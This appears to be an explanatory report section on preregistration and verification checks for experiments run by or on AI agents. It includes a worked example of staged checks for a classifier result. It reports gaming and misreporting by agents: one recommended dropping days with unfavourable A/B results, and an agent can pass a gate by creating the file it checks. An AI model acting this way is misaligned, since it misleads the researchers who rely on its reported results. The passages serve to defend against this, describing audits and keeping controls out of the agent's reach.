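In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes that researchers publish their plans before they collect data in experiments on AI agents, such as tests for human-like biases. They would record the exact model version, prompts, settings, exclusion rules and main test, and how many variants they had already tried. Vaccaro illustrates the need with 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull estimates towards it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across versions.

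The same reasoning applies when agents do the research, since they can also try many versions with little effort. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended dropping the days with unfavourable results. The team now audits finished sessions for such advice.

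One objection is that preset plans hinder exploration, and some important findings come from experiments nobody planned. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and confirm them in a separate, preregistered experiment. A plan can also contain branches, such as using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Relying on a separate experiment is a good answer when one is easy to run, but less convincing when the first experiment used up the computing budget or the only test data.

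Researchers could also explore first and register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's template asks them to disclose their pilots, but they could lie. Research systems have an advantage because the scaffold can log every run automatically. The agent shouldn't keep this log itself. *FARS* (2026) points out that deviations are hard to detect afterwards when the same agent runs the experiments and reports on them.

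### A sequence of checks for one classifier

Suppose an agent reports that a new layer raises a classifier's accuracy at detecting a disease in scans from 88% to 89%. Half of the patients have the disease, one training run takes ten minutes, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. A system could apply the following checks, starting with the fastest.

| Check | Extra training runs | Continue if |
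|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the score from the stored predictions | 0 | It matches the run named in the report |
| Search for near-duplicates, and for patients on both sides of the split | 0 | There is no overlap |
| Check the initial loss, then train on a single batch for a few seconds | 0 | The loss starts near 0.69 (ln 2) and falls almost to zero |
| Train on blank images | 1 | Accuracy is about 50% |
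| Shuffle the labels by patient before the split and rerun everything | 5 | Average accuracy is about 50% |
| Tune the old method with as many trials as the new one had | 25 | The old method still scores lower |
| Train both methods with the same 16 seeds | 32 | The 95% interval for the gain lies above zero |
| Replace the new layer with an ordinary one of the same size, try three learning rates and train with 16 seeds | 19 | The gain disappears |

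The full sequence takes 82 training runs, or about 14 hours. If the shuffled labels reveal a leak, they do so after six runs, before tuning starts.

The system should stop at the first failure, fix the cause and rerun all the checks from the first one, because a fix can introduce a new error. If the agent has already used the test scores to make choices, it also needs new test data. If nobody can explain the failure, the verdict should be "inconclusive".

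When comparing seeds, the system can stop after eight pairs if the new method isn't ahead on average. When there is no real gain, this saves 16 runs about half the time, and it abandons a true gain of 1 point only about 2% of the time. The system must not stop early because the result looks good, or add seeds because the result is almost significant, since both raise the false positive rate.

This sequence suits a claim about a new layer. If the agent had credited the improvement to pre-training, the system would also need to test the same network with random initial weights.

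### False alarms and faulty controls

False alarms add up across checks, as they do across significance tests. Twenty independent checks that each flag 5% of sound results will together raise at least one flag on 64% of them. A Bonferroni correction would reduce that to about 5%, but the stricter thresholds would also miss more flaws.

A system could reduce false alarms by repeating a failed check with new seeds and raising an alarm only if it fails again. If the two attempts are independent, this cuts a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.25% but also lowers an 80% detection rate to 64%. Repetition doesn't help with errors that aren't random. A scan that wrongly flags two similar exam questions as copies will flag them again. A system also can't rely on a language model to review every alarm, since the log-reading auditor that Luo and colleagues tested flagged 30% of sound projects.

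The code for a control can also be wrong. In the diamond study, one diagnostic had no valid standard error because a number was too large for its storage format. An agent corrected the calculation and reanalysed the same data with the same cutoff. That bug was easy to notice because the output was undefined. A script that shuffles the labels too late is harder to catch because its score looks normal. To guard against this, a system could introduce a known flaw, such as selecting predictors with the test labels, and confirm that the score on shuffled labels rises.

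An agent that knows about a check can pass it without doing the work the check is meant to verify. For example, if a gate only tests whether a file exists, the agent can simply create the file. ARATest (He and colleagues) instructs the agent that runs its new experiments not to change the metric, drop a baseline or loosen the decision rule after a failure. Keeping the control code and test labels where the agent can't reach them would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

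Protected code still can't check whether a control fits the claim. The first design in the diamond study would have passed any script that compared predictions with measurements. The principal investigator recognized that interpolation would have made the same predictions and rejected the design.
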